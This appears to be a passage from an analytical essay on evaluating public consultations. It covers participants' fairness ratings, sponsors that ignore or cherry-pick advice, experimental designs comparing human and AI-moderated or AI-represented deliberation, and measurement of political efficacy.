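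People who value a hearing are arguably not making a mistake. Being listened to with respect is worth having even when it changes nothing, as when a doctor listens to a patient whose illness has no cure. The New Jersey litigants chose hearings that took longer, and it would be presumptuous to tell them they should have wanted a faster settlement. Dale Miller's research also suggests that Americans overestimate how far self-interest drives their own opinions and behaviour. Someone who says beforehand that only the result matters may therefore be wrong about themselves and find this out during the procedure.

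Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people judge procedures differently before and after going through them. People choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to give them a good result, but people judging it afterwards cared most about how they had been treated. Tyler and colleagues think the later view is the better one, because it rests on experience. MacCoun finds it hard to rule out cognitive dissonance, since people who can no longer change the result have a reason to decide that something else mattered more. Organisers of AI consultations nearly always ask for ratings afterwards, when people give the most weight to treatment and the least to influence.

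The reply is convincing about respect but gives much less support to a sponsor that relies on its ratings. The woman in the courtroom presumably wanted to tell her story to a judge who had yet to decide her case, not just to a sympathetic listener. This judge had already decided but appeared not to have, so Freeman and Langbein's exception for satisfaction gained by misleading people applies to her. A participant who knows that a forum only advises, knows what the company has already settled, and still calls the forum fair has not been misled. The useful test is whether participants would give the same ratings if they knew what the sponsor knows.

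Hildreth and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that if voice raises people's hopes of getting what they want, a company that listens only for show will disappoint them, and its pretence may backfire. Their results give this little support. Among people who lost the creativity contest in the second experiment, those who had argued their case reacted more favourably to the experiment and the experimenter than those who had not. The prize, a chance of a $50 gift certificate, may have been too small to make losers angry, but the experiment provides no evidence that raising their hopes did any harm.

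MacCoun suggests studying the matter without first deciding which results are just. Researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with what it does. They can also study the authorities, who have received much less attention than citizens, and ask why an organisation chose a procedure and how it described that procedure to participants.

### Why powerless bodies keep going

The French political scientists Alice Mazeaud and Guillaume Gourgues ask why governments keep holding consultations that have so little effect on policy, in a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (edited by Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does, 2023). They studied French regional councils, several of which created ambitious participation programmes after left-wing coalitions won the 2004 elections.

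The councils hired participation specialists, who had their own budgets and sometimes their own departments. Other departments remained in charge of transport, schools and the environment, so the specialists could run an excellent citizens' panel on railways but could not promise that the transport department would take any notice. They concentrated on what they could control, which was showing that the event had taken place, had attracted the public and had gone well. Since other departments could hold consultations too, the specialists also had to keep inventing new formats to justify their jobs. Over time, the lack of effect on decisions came to seem a normal part of the work rather than a failure.

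Mazeaud and Gourgues find something similar in national government. Since 2002, an independent authority, the National Commission for Public Debate, has organised compulsory debates on large projects such as infrastructure. Parliament made it independent on the condition that it would not give an opinion on whether a project should go ahead. Developers must respond to the debate but don't have to follow it. The commission says that developers changed 88 of 91 projects after a debate, but developers choose what to change, and the figure counts a new access road the same as a cancelled runway.

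In 2019, the French government asked the commission's president to help with its planned National Great Debate. She withdrew, criticising the government for lacking impartiality and wanting to keep control of the conclusions. The government went ahead without the commission. Mazeaud and Gourgues conclude that the French state accepts new forms of participation only if it can neutralise their effects.

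Their evidence comes from one country and explains only why organisations hold consultations. The voice effect helps explain why participants like them, since people who have had a respectful hearing tend to say that an event went well. Staff need events that visibly go well, and neither group needs the result to change anything, so such a programme can continue for years on good ratings without anyone lying about them.

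Disappointment tends to come later, when the outcome is public. France's Citizens' Climate Convention, an assembly of randomly selected citizens, drew much admiration and then fierce criticism because the government adopted so little of what the assembly proposed. A survey on the last day of such an assembly would miss this disappointment.

### Detecting a consultation that changed nothing

A sponsor that adopts only the recommendations it already agreed with is harder to spot than one that ignores them all, because it can point to the ones it adopted. Researchers call this cherry-picking. In another chapter of the book that Jacquet and colleagues edited, Julien Vrydagh proposes detecting it by comparing documents from three dates to see what the sponsor said it wanted before the consultation, what participants recommended, and what the sponsor then did.

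Vrydagh tried the method on the Ouderpanel, a panel of 24 parents whom the Flemish education minister consulted in 2015 and 2016 about a reform of secondary schools. The parents met over three weekends. He divided their report into 148 ideas, compared them with the coalition agreement and a policy note the minister had written at the start of her term, and then searched 21 later legal documents for them.

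| How the parents' idea related to the minister's earlier position | Ideas | Fully adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Matched it | 35 | 17 (49%) |
| Added to it | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Was new | 86 | 9 (10%) |
| Conflicted with it | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Total | 148 | 31 (21%) |

The minister fully adopted 31 of the 148 ideas and partly adopted 26. She did not adopt the other 91 and did not explain why. Seventeen of the 31 matched what she had already said she would do, which leaves 14 ideas, or about 9 per cent of the total, that she may have fully adopted because of the parents.

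Even those 14 may have come from elsewhere, such as a trade union or newspaper campaign that made the same point. The method is better at showing that a consultation had no effect than at proving that it had one. A low adoption rate also doesn't prove bad faith, since Vrydagh notes that officials face legal limits, tight deadlines, coalition partners and recommendations too vague to carry out. The 17 matching ideas may also have mattered, if the parents' support helped the minister keep a plan that her colleagues wanted to drop.

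The sponsor can also influence the recommendations before anyone counts them. The president of the largest union in Flemish education complained about how the organisers had selected the 30 experts who assisted the parents, and claimed that some of the parents' ideas came word for word from those experts' work. If he was right, some of the advice that looked independent came from experts the organisers had chosen. Vrydagh did not investigate the claim, and the method would count such ideas as the parents' own.

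### Reading a fairness score from an AI company's forum

Suppose an AI company holds an advisory forum with trained moderators, balanced briefing materials and enough time for everyone to speak, and participants rate its fairness at 8.5 out of 10. The research gives good reasons to expect such a score if the company will follow the advice, and almost equally good reasons to expect it if the company will ignore it. In both cases participants get a respectful hearing, and they fill in the survey before they can see what the company does with their advice.

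A rough calculation shows how little an observer can learn from a high score. Suppose that 90 out of 100 companies that intend to use the advice would score above 8, and so would 80 out of 100 companies that don't. These figures are invented, but the gap is plausible if ratings depend mostly on how people are treated on the day. An observer who starts out thinking that the two kinds of company are equally common should, after seeing a high score, raise the chance that the company intends to use the advice from 50 per cent to 53 per cent (90 out of 170). After a low score, the chance falls to 33 per cent (10 out of 30), so a low score is more informative, though much rarer.

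Prior opinions can also raise the score. Political scientists have argued over whether fair procedures make people regard an institution as legitimate or people who already accept the institution are more likely to call its procedures fair. MacCoun thinks the first effect is well supported and that both almost certainly happen. Some of the 8.5 may therefore come from people who joined a company's forum because they already liked its products.

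The score is still useful. A 4 would suggest that someone had dominated the discussion or a moderator had been rude, which the organisers should look into. Participants deserve fair treatment, so an 8.5 is a good result for the weekend. Fairness also matters to the sponsor, because people act on their sense of it. In a study of non-binding arbitration in American federal courts, whether people accepted an award was more strongly related to their judgement of the procedure than to the size of the award. A company can reasonably expect participants to take an unwelcome norm better after a fair forum, which benefits the company whether or not the norm is good.

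Nobody can tell whether an organiser listened to a forum unless someone recorded the organiser's position beforehand. Some AI companies make this easier than governments do, because they publish their norms and date each version. Suppose a company puts 30 proposals to a forum, participants support 20 of them, and the company adopts 12 of those within a year. If the company's plans from the month before the forum already contained nine of the 12, the forum added at most three. The company could publish those plans in a sealed or dated form before recruiting participants, and later explain why it turned down the other eight proposals they supported.

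The company could also tell participants at the start which questions are still open. This might lower its ratings, since people have less reason to feel that they matter if they learn that half the agenda is already settled. But a rating of 7 from people who know how little is open is more informative about the forum than an 8.5 from people who assume that everything is open.

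## Comparing ratings between processes

If participants rate a company's forum 7 out of 10, the company can't tell from that rating whether a different format would have scored 6 or 8. It also can't assume that a 7 reflects well on the forum, because people in Hildreth and colleagues' creativity contest gave the equivalent of about 7.3 out of 10 to a process that had just denied them a say. To find out what the briefing, the moderators or the software contributed, an evaluator has to compare ratings of at least two processes. Published scores from different organisations can't be used for that comparison, so researchers build it into the study.

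### Giving different people different processes

Suppose a company wants to know whether AI moderators do as well as human ones. If participants choose their moderator, people who like AI will pick the AI one and probably rate it highly. If the organisers assign moderators at random, people inclined to give high or low ratings will be spread across both groups, so any difference in average ratings beyond what chance would produce comes from the moderators.

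*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned people to reflect on a policy with the help of an AI system, reflect on it without help, or watch an unrelated video before a text discussion in groups of three. The control group watched the video so that all participants would have done an activity before the discussion.

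Even with random assignment, a comparison can be biased if people drop out before rating the process. For example, if 100 people join a tedious process that 70 would rate 8 and 30 would rate 3, the average would be 6.5. But if 20 of the unhappy ones leave before the survey, the average rises to 7.4, and the process looks better than one that kept everyone and averaged 7. Researchers in the self-reflection experiment found no significant difference in dropout rates between its three conditions.

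People who talk to one another also tend to give similar ratings, since one rude member can spoil a discussion for the whole group. A study of 300 people in small groups therefore contains less information than 300 separate opinions. If r is the correlation between the ratings of people in the same group, and each group has m members, a common approximation is:

effective number of participants = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

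If ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.2, 300 people in groups of three give about as much information as 214 independent participants, and 300 people in groups of eight give only as much as 125.

Organisers who already run many small groups could use random assignment with little extra effort. In the 2025 forum on wearables, for instance, the lab could have turned off the moderating software's arguments for and against each proposal in a random half of the groups, to test whether those arguments made some participants feel steered.

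*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants on Stanford's platform rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human moderator on several questions. These included whether the small-group discussion had been valuable and whether the group had considered opposing arguments. However, ratings at Stanford's forums on AI have been so high that a ceiling effect could hide a difference between the two kinds of moderator.

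Some experiments compare whole procedures. In a field experiment with 215 high school students, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam compared how voting directly on a decision and deliberating about it affected the perceived legitimacy of decisions. Such a comparison can help an organiser choose between two procedures, but it can't explain a difference in perceived legitimacy, because voting and deliberating differ in how long people spend, who speaks and how the group reaches a result.

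### Giving the same people several processes

Researchers can also ask each person to try every process, which controls for differences between people more thoroughly than a lottery does because each person serves as their own baseline. This helps with social desirability, which was associated with higher satisfaction in all three processes that Anthis and colleagues compared. If a polite participant adds a point to every rating, the extra point cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one of that person's ratings from another. Politeness can still inflate the average ratings, even when the differences between them are accurate.

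The design also needs fewer people. If s is the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread around their average) and n people rate each of two processes, the variance of the difference between the two averages is:

different people: 2s² / n

same people: 2s² × (1 − r) / n

Suppose the correlation (r) between the two ratings each person gives is 0.5, and the average ratings of the two processes really differ by 0.24 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator needs about 545 people in total if each tries one process, but only about 136 if each tries both.

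When the same people try several processes, each one changes how they see the next. They may be tired by the third, or have learned how the task works. Researchers randomise the order so that each process comes first, second and third about equally often. This balances the effects of tiredness and practice, but people still compare each process with the ones before it. Someone who has just argued for her own budget may find it dull to watch an AI system write one alone, though she might have thought it perfectly good if she had seen nothing else. Participants in a real consultation normally experience a single process, so ratings from people who have tried three may exaggerate differences that ordinary participants would barely notice.

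An evaluator can check whether trying one process affected people's ratings of the next by comparing only the rating each person gave to the first process they tried. In a study of 746 people and three processes, that leaves about 249 people per process, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

### Varying several features at once

A factorial design varies two or more features independently. The smallest version, the 2 × 2 design, has two features with two options each, which makes four groups. A company could vary whether a human or an AI system moderates a discussion, and whether participants learn at the start which questions the company has already settled. It could then measure how much this disclosure lowers the ratings, and whether it lowers them more under an AI moderator.

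An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature depends on another. Interactions are often the most useful result for an organiser and the hardest to measure. In a 2 × 2 design, estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one feature takes about four times as many people. Each new feature also doubles the number of groups, so a design with five features would need 32.

### Taking part and being represented

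Anthis and colleagues had every participant go through three processes in random order. Each process produced a budget for a different AI safety topic, such as deepfakes or privacy, drawn at random from six.

- In the direct discussion, the participant joined a text chat with four AI agents, each playing an invented person, while another AI system called the Policy Writer drafted and revised the budget.
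- With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the same kind of chat.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, took account of four mock interviews with invented people, and worked out the budget alone.

Participants did not interact with other people in any of the processes. Even the "direct discussion" was with machines, so its ratings can't be treated as ratings of a citizens' meeting. When the researchers asked people to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly, but nobody in the study had tried the human discussion.

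The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't quietly change them to fit the results. They predicted that people would rate the direct discussion above the AI representative, and the AI representative above the single AI, for both satisfaction and procedural justice (the study's term for how fair people thought the process was). Of the 814 people who finished, they excluded 68 for failing an attention check. Neither figure includes people who quit partway, and those who found the processes tedious were probably the most likely to quit.

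At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. The averages were 7.6 for the direct discussion, 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The processes ranked in this order on every measure of satisfaction, as the researchers had predicted. For procedural justice, the direct discussion and the AI representative both scored higher than the single AI but did not differ significantly from each other.

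People may still have found one process fairer than the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so the data fit a tiny advantage for the representative, no difference, or a modest advantage for the direct discussion. The upper end is as large as the difference on the satisfaction questionnaire, which the researchers did count as significant.

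Participants' comments help explain their preferences. Some who liked the representative said it had conveyed their priorities accurately and kept the discussion agreeable. Others complained of having "no agency", and one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". In the direct discussion, some people struggled to keep up with the AI agents. The gap in satisfaction barely changed when the researchers controlled for how accurately people thought their agent had represented them, so inaccurate representation doesn't explain the preference for taking part. That fits the group-value model, though the study didn't test the model directly.

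The researchers also varied how cooperative each participant's agent was. People whose agents were less cooperative, and pushed harder for their wishes, viewed being represented more favourably. An organiser who chose a design by satisfaction alone would therefore be tempted to make every agent more aggressive. In the team's separate trials with simulated people, less cooperative agents pulled the budget towards their own side. Four priorities share that budget, so a gain for one person can leave less for another. Each participant rated only their own experience, and no human lost out to an aggressive agent.

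Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process, and their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points in the direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative. Some of that movement probably has nothing to do with either process, since few people would divide 100 points among four priorities exactly the same way twice. A group that answered twice with no discussion in between would have shown how much answers change on their own.

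No real policy was at stake in the experiment. If the money had been real, participants might have cared more about speaking for themselves, or they might have preferred a skilled representative, as people often do in court. The experiment gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, so a company shouldn't assume that the same gap would appear in a consultation whose result it meant to use.

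### How much of the gap the representatives closed

The study's abstract reports that AI representatives "recovered 68%" of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and the direct discussion. This figure is the representatives' advantage over the single AI divided by the direct discussion's advantage over the single AI, using ratings from the adapted USE questionnaire. The same calculation gives lower figures for the study's other two measures of satisfaction.

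| Measure | Representative's advantage over single AI | Direct discussion's advantage over single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the process, asked during it | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction rating after all three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Procedural justice after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

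The advantages are in standard deviations. The 68 and 82 per cent are the study's own figures, while the 40 and 58 per cent are calculated from the rounded effect sizes it reports. The headline uses the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. This measure is reasonable to prefer because it combines several questions, which participants answered straight after each process. But a reader who sees only the 68 per cent will not know that another reasonable measure gives 40.

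The share recovered is also an awkward measure because it depends on the baseline. The representative fell short of the direct discussion by 0.12 standard deviations on both the satisfaction questionnaire and the ratings during the process. But the share recovered was 68 per cent on the questionnaire and 40 per cent on the ratings during the process, because participants disliked the single AI more on the questionnaire.

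The share of the gap that the representative recovers depends partly on the single AI's score. In average ratings out of 10, the representative recovered 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap between the single AI and the direct discussion. That is about 53 per cent, which differs from the 58 per cent in the table partly because of rounding. If the single AI had scored 3.1 and the other two scores had stayed the same, the share would have risen to 84 per cent without anyone becoming happier with their representative. The 0.7-point difference between the representative and the direct discussion is easier to interpret.

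The direct discussion's lead over the single AI grew from 0.20 during the processes to 0.38 straight after them and 0.57 at the end. This may be a contrast effect, because participants had seen more of the alternatives by the later ratings. But the three questions were worded differently, and the final one's unflattering description of the single AI may also have widened the gap.

The researchers' main argument for representatives is that they could take part in many more discussions than people have time for, including ones that are technical or involve confidential information. That may justify a small loss of satisfaction. But the satisfaction ratings don't test this argument, which is about how many people a consultation can include.

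### Testing whether the losers accept the result

A consultation can easily get a high average satisfaction rating, because most participants usually get something close to what they wanted. Suppose a vote splits 80 to 20 and the winners rate the process 9 whichever procedure is used. If a better procedure raises the losers' ratings from 3 to 7, the average rises only from 7.8 to 8.6. Losers' consent, meaning acceptance of the process by people who disliked the outcome, is harder to get because they have a reason to reject the process. It also matters more to a sponsor, because these are the people likely to complain about the decision.

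Comparing losers across two processes can mislead, even after random assignment, because a process can change who the losers are. Suppose 40 people oppose a norm. Half object mildly and would rate its acceptability at 7, and half object strongly and would rate it at 3, so their average is 5. If a discussion persuades all the mild objectors to support the norm, only the strong objectors are still losers, and the average falls to 3. The discussion appears to have made losers less accepting, although nobody's opinion of the norm got worse. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by grouping people by the views they held before the process began.

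The experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* solved the problem by making all 181 participants lose all three votes, so the process could not affect who was in the losing group.

The 2 × 2 design varied two features. The first was a spoken interview of about 45 minutes, in which an AI asked people about their lives, their work and the three topics. The second was a display of other people's views, which participants saw after voting. It showed interviewees as figures on a chart, placed by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on a figure to read about that person's life and hear parts of the interview in the person's own voice. They had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support.

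| Difference from people who had neither, in standard deviations | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decisions were made | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The first two columns come from the study, and the last adds up its effects for the display, the interview and their interaction. The display had its clearest effects on trust and understanding (p < 0.001 for both, meaning that differences at least this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the display had no effect). It made little difference to people's opinions of the proposals, how certain they were, or how much they wanted to meet the other participants. So participants trusted the process more while still disagreeing with its decisions, as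 losers' consent requires.

The evidence on abiding by the decisions is much weaker. The effect of 0.34 has a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers ran 54 tests, of the display, the interview and their interaction on 18 measures. By chance alone, about five of these would have p-values below 0.1, the loosest threshold they mark as significant. Agreement with the statement closest to losers' consent, about still adhering to decisions one disagreed with, rose by only 0.14 points (most scales had seven points), which was far from significant.

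The display also raised trust much more among people who had not given an interview (0.71 standard deviations) than among those who had (0.18). The researchers suggest that interviewed participants felt more invested and reacted worse when the decisions went against them, which resembles the frustration effect. That is plausible, but the interviewed participants had also agreed to a long interview and come back about a week later to vote, whereas the researchers recruited new people for the other groups. People who return may be more patient or better disposed towards the study, so the comparison between interviewed and other participants is less reliable than the one between people who did and didn't see the display.

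In follow-up interviews, 22 volunteers from the four groups talked a lot about feeling heard. One participant who had neither the interview nor the display during the process dismissed it as "some bull". One person who had only the interview felt truly heard, but others in that group did not know what had happened to their answers. A participant who saw the display but had no interview thought that the interviewees' chance to speak "gave meat to their vote". Some people who had both the interview and the display wondered whether anybody had opened their profile.

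These comments suggest that people want a chance to speak and evidence that somebody listened. Organisers could tell participants how many people had read or heard their contribution, but the researchers worried that this would lead people to perform for an audience, as they do on social media.

Since everyone lost, the experiment can't show how much the display would matter compared with winning. Other research suggests that winning matters more. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that governments can do little to win acceptance for their policies by improving procedures, because people respond mainly to whether they got the outcome they wanted. They accept that people value fair procedures, and dispute only how much this leads people to accept decisions. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome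 Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable if it went their way, but having influence over it generally did not make it more acceptable.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the more hopeful research on procedural fairness described in the previous section. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers ask. A participant may think better of the organisers after a respectful hearing and still refuse to accept the decision, so an experiment that measures opinions of the authority can find a larger effect of procedure than one that measures acceptance. The results on the display fit this explanation, since it raised trust in the process about twice as much as willingness to abide by the decisions. An experiment that randomly assigned both the display and winning or losing could measure both effects in the same people.

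### Whether a persuasive display makes a decision more legitimate

Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display agreed almost 1.5 points more strongly that they trusted the legitimacy of the votes. But the researchers had fixed each result without a real vote, and they chose which profiles to display so that the crowd appeared to support it.

Supporters of the proposal to raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour saw a set of people whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, while opponents saw a set averaging 63. The supporters' set leaned against the proposal even though an AI model predicted high support for 23 of the 38 people in the pool it was drawn from, which consisted of real interviewees whose stories were relevant enough to feature.

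The researchers had good reasons to mislead participants, since they needed everyone to lose, and they had ethical approval. The method still shows how far ratings can rise without any improvement in the decision. Only the selection of profiles was misleading. The voices and stories were real, and the researchers kept the predicted scores unchanged because a mismatch between someone's words and their score might have made participants suspicious. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real but felt reassured after finding their own recording among the profiles. The recording proved that the people were real, but it was a mistake to find the result more believable because of it.

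Among participants who had only voted, those who saw the display also agreed about 1 point more strongly that their input had been valuable, although nobody's input had affected any of the decisions.

There is a good argument that an honest version of the display would make a decision more legitimate in the normative sense. People who lose a vote are arguably entitled to know how many others disagreed with them and why. A display with accurate figures and a fair sample of reasons gives them that, whether or not their ratings go up. But this justification depends on the display's accuracy, which participants couldn't judge from what they saw.

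An experiment could test this by showing some participants the true spread of opinion and others a slanted one. If trust rose equally in both groups, the ratings would be useless for telling an honest display from a dishonest one. If it rose more with the honest display, evaluators would have some reason to take the ratings as a sign of honesty. Every display in the experiment discussed here was slanted, so its results cannot answer the question.

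Several volunteers asked for changes other than a better display, including reasons why a proposal had failed, a chance to revise or vote again, and a guarantee that a minimum number of people would see each profile. Some pointed to local elections, where the count is public and the officials are identifiable. A company could meet part of this demand by publishing every vote from a forum under a code that only the voter knows, so participants could find their own vote and add up the total themselves.

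In an advisory forum, even an accurate display of participants' views explains only part of the decision. Suppose the company in Ines's consultation allows the chatbot romance she opposed, then shows her recordings of three users who wanted it, one of them a lonely widower. She may respect those users more and trust the process more as a result. But the company made the decision, perhaps because romantic chatbots bring in subscriptions, and she can't learn its reasons from the recordings. To judge whether the decision deserves her acceptance, she would need to know those reasons, including any commercial ones.

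## Measuring change in political efficacy and asking again after the decision

Ines gave 9 out of 10 for her ability to take part in decisions about chatbots, and 2 for how much AI companies care what people like her think. Neither answer shows whether the consultation changed her views, because she may have held them already. One survey is enough to measure her opinion of the consultation itself, since she had none until it happened. But people have beliefs about their own competence and about institutions before they are consulted. Organisers often hope to strengthen those beliefs, so an evaluator has to measure efficacy at least twice.

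### Subtracting the control group's change

Surveying participants twice isn't enough to show that a consultation changed their political efficacy, because efficacy also changes without one. Nabatchi (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy and Citizenship*, reproduces answers from the American national election surveys. The share of respondents who agreed that people like them had no say in what the government does was 36 per cent in 1992, 56 per cent in 1994, 29 per cent in 2002 and 49 per cent in 2008. An organiser who surveyed a citizens' panel in 1992 and again in 1994 might have concluded that the panel had lowered its members' confidence, when confidence had fallen across the country.

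Evaluators therefore put the same questions to a control group on the same dates, and calculate:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

Suppose a company holds a forum and surveys both groups twice, asking them to rate from 0 to 10 how much AI companies care what people like them think. Between the two surveys, the company happens to announce new protections for teenagers.

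| Invented averages | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3.2 | 4.6 | +1.4 |
| Control group | 3.3 | 3.8 | +0.5 |

The estimated effect of the forum is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 points. An evaluator who surveyed only participants would credit the forum with 1.4 points, including the part that came from the announcement.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because it combines the random error in four averages. If the standard deviation of the answers is 2, and people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error with 200 people in each group is about 0.4 points. With 20 people in each group it is about 1.2 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell an effect of 0.9 from no effect.

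Subtracting the control group's change assumes that participants would have changed by the same amount if they had stayed at home. Random assignment makes this reasonable, but many people will decline their invitations, as most did for Meta's 2023 forum, and those who accept probably differ from those who decline. An evaluator can instead compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group. If the invited group gains 0.36 points more than the control group and 40 per cent of those invited attend, the effect on those who attend is 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9 points. This requires surveying the people who declined and assuming that the invitation alone did not change their views.

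Some organisers can't assign people at random, because anyone may come. Evaluators can then compare participants with similar non-participants, but the two groups may differ from the start. In her dissertation, *Deliberative Democracy*, Nabatchi found that people who came to an American town meeting had significantly lower external efficacy beforehand than people who did not. Such a group's efficacy may rise whatever happens at the meeting. For example, if some people sign up because an official has just treated them badly, their opinion of officials will tend to return to its usual level. Nabatchi used several statistical methods to allow for differences between the groups, including propensity score matching, which compares participants with non-participants who had a similar estimated chance of attending. Matching can only allow for differences that the survey has measured.

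### When taking part changes the scale

A control group doesn't solve the problem of response shift, in which an experience alters how people use a rating scale. For example, a hypothetical participant rates his ability to take part in decisions about chatbots at 7 before a weekend forum, because he thinks the rules are common sense. At the forum he hears about users in crisis, privacy law and the ways people trick chatbots into breaking rules. He can now discuss these issues, but he also sees how much he doesn't understand, so he rates himself 6. The survey records a loss of 1 point even though he has become more capable. People in the control group didn't attend the forum, so their standards didn't change.

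One remedy is to ask participants afterwards to rate their earlier selves as well. If Tomas now thinks he deserved a 3 before the forum, his gain is 3 points when both ratings use the same standard. *Civic (Re)socialisation* also relies on participants' own sense of change, and compares their reports between two countries, between face-to-face and online deliberation, and over shorter and longer periods. However, cognitive dissonance may make people who have given up a weekend remember themselves as more ignorant than they were. An evaluator can use both methods and publish both results. If Tomas's forum shows a small loss by one method and a large gain by the other, the evaluator cannot tell how much participants' ability changed.

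More concrete questions reduce the problem. Asking "Could you explain to a friend why a chatbot might refuse a request?" leaves less room for changing standards than asking whether people feel able to take part. Factual quizzes, like those at the Stanford forums, leave even less room, but they test knowledge, which can increase without making people feel more entitled to speak.

### What studies of deliberation have found

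There are theoretical reasons to expect participation to raise both kinds of efficacy. Nabatchi traces the case for internal efficacy to the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued in 1970 that people learn the skills of self-government by practising it. The case for external efficacy is that participation persuades people that the authorities respond to them. This can happen even if the authorities don't respond, so a rise in external efficacy can mean that participants' beliefs have become less accurate, as when they trust a company more after a forum it means to ignore.

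Nabatchi studied a 21st Century Town Meeting, a format AmericaSpeaks uses to bring large groups together to discuss community issues and make recommendations to officials. She surveyed participants and non-participants at three points in time. Internal and external efficacy both rose among participants, but only the rise in external efficacy was statistically significant, and it persisted in the last survey. She concluded that the evidence partly supports the claim that deliberation makes people feel more politically capable.

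*The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, a study of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, has a stronger design because it uses the random selection of participants as a natural experiment. It compares people with others and with themselves at an earlier time. Two full days in the assembly increased participants' external efficacy and political knowledge.

Internal efficacy has proved harder to raise. *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*, by Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, reports on an online panel about transport in central Turku, Finland. The organisers wrote to 12,000 residents, and 171 confirmed that they would take part, for a reward of 50 euros. In May 2020, the researchers randomly assigned them to 21 small groups, 11 of which included city councillors.

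| What the researchers asked about | Before | After | Change | Change in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for deliberative democracy (1–4) | 3.02 | 3.49 | +0.47 | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Familiarity with urban planning in Turku (1–4) | 2.35 | 2.59 | +0.24 | 0.30 | below 0.001 |
| External efficacy (1–4) | 2.72 | 2.79 | +0.06 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| Confidence in one's own ability to participate in politics (1–4) | 3.22 | 3.24 | +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
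| Trust in political institutions (0–10) | 6.36 | 6.43 | +0.07 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The changes in standard deviations are the raw changes divided by the standard deviation of the answers before the event. External efficacy rose by only 0.06 on a four-point scale, but the answers before the event varied so little that this equals 0.23 standard deviations. The effect could look negligible to a reader who sees only the first figure, or fairly substantial to one who sees only the second.

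Värttö and colleagues count familiarity with urban planning as internal efficacy at the local level, and take its rise to mean that participants felt more able to influence local politics. But the statement participants rated doesn't measure influence. People who have read a briefing on transport policy will feel more familiar with the subject, but may still think that nobody at city hall would listen to them. Similarly, in experimental research on group decision-making, people who deliberated face to face felt more competent at deliberating than people who only voted, but no more competent in politics generally.

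Every participant in Turku deliberated, so there is no control group to compare the table's changes against. The panel met as the COVID-19 pandemic was spreading, which could have altered people's views of government by itself. Participants may also have come to understand the questions differently, which is known as response shift. The two questions on support for deliberative democracy had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74 before the event and 0.60 after it, so people's answers to them were less closely related by the end. Response shift could explain this, or so many participants may have agreed with both questions that there was little variation left.

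The panel does allow one comparison between randomly assigned groups. External efficacy rose by 0.12 in the groups with councillors and by 0.01 in the groups without them. The researchers compared only the scores after the event, where the difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and concluded that the councillors' presence had made no difference. But the groups with councillors had started 0.05 lower, so their gain was 0.11 greater. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that this difference in gains would have been significant at the 5 per cent level. That would still be weak evidence, since the researchers examined many measures and people in the same discussion group tend to answer alike. Satisfaction with local democracy followed the same pattern, which makes it more plausible that meeting a decision-maker persuades people that decision-makers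 listen. An AI company might get the same gain by sending its product managers to join the small groups, whether or not they had any power over the product.

Results also conflict between studies. Värttö and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment from 2010, by a team that included two of them, in which political trust rose but efficacy did not. In Turku, external efficacy rose but trust did not. Another Finnish study, in which citizens and politicians discussed a municipal merger, found no increase in either. Värttö and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs for the finding that taking part in democratic innovations shapes attitudes towards political institutions. Even a precise average across studies would be a poor guide to a forum on chatbots, because most of this research concerns governments, which participants can vote out.

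How long any gain lasts is even less certain. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of whether such forums have lasting effects on participants, or any effects on people who did not attend. They found the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

### A claim of 220 per cent growth

MosaicLab's *Deliberation and Democratic Trust* (2021) covers ten deliberative panels that the Australian firm ran for nine councils in Victoria in 2020 and 2021. Most of the panels wrote a long-term vision for their area. It reports that the number of participants who felt confident that their recommendations would influence decisions grew by 220 per cent.

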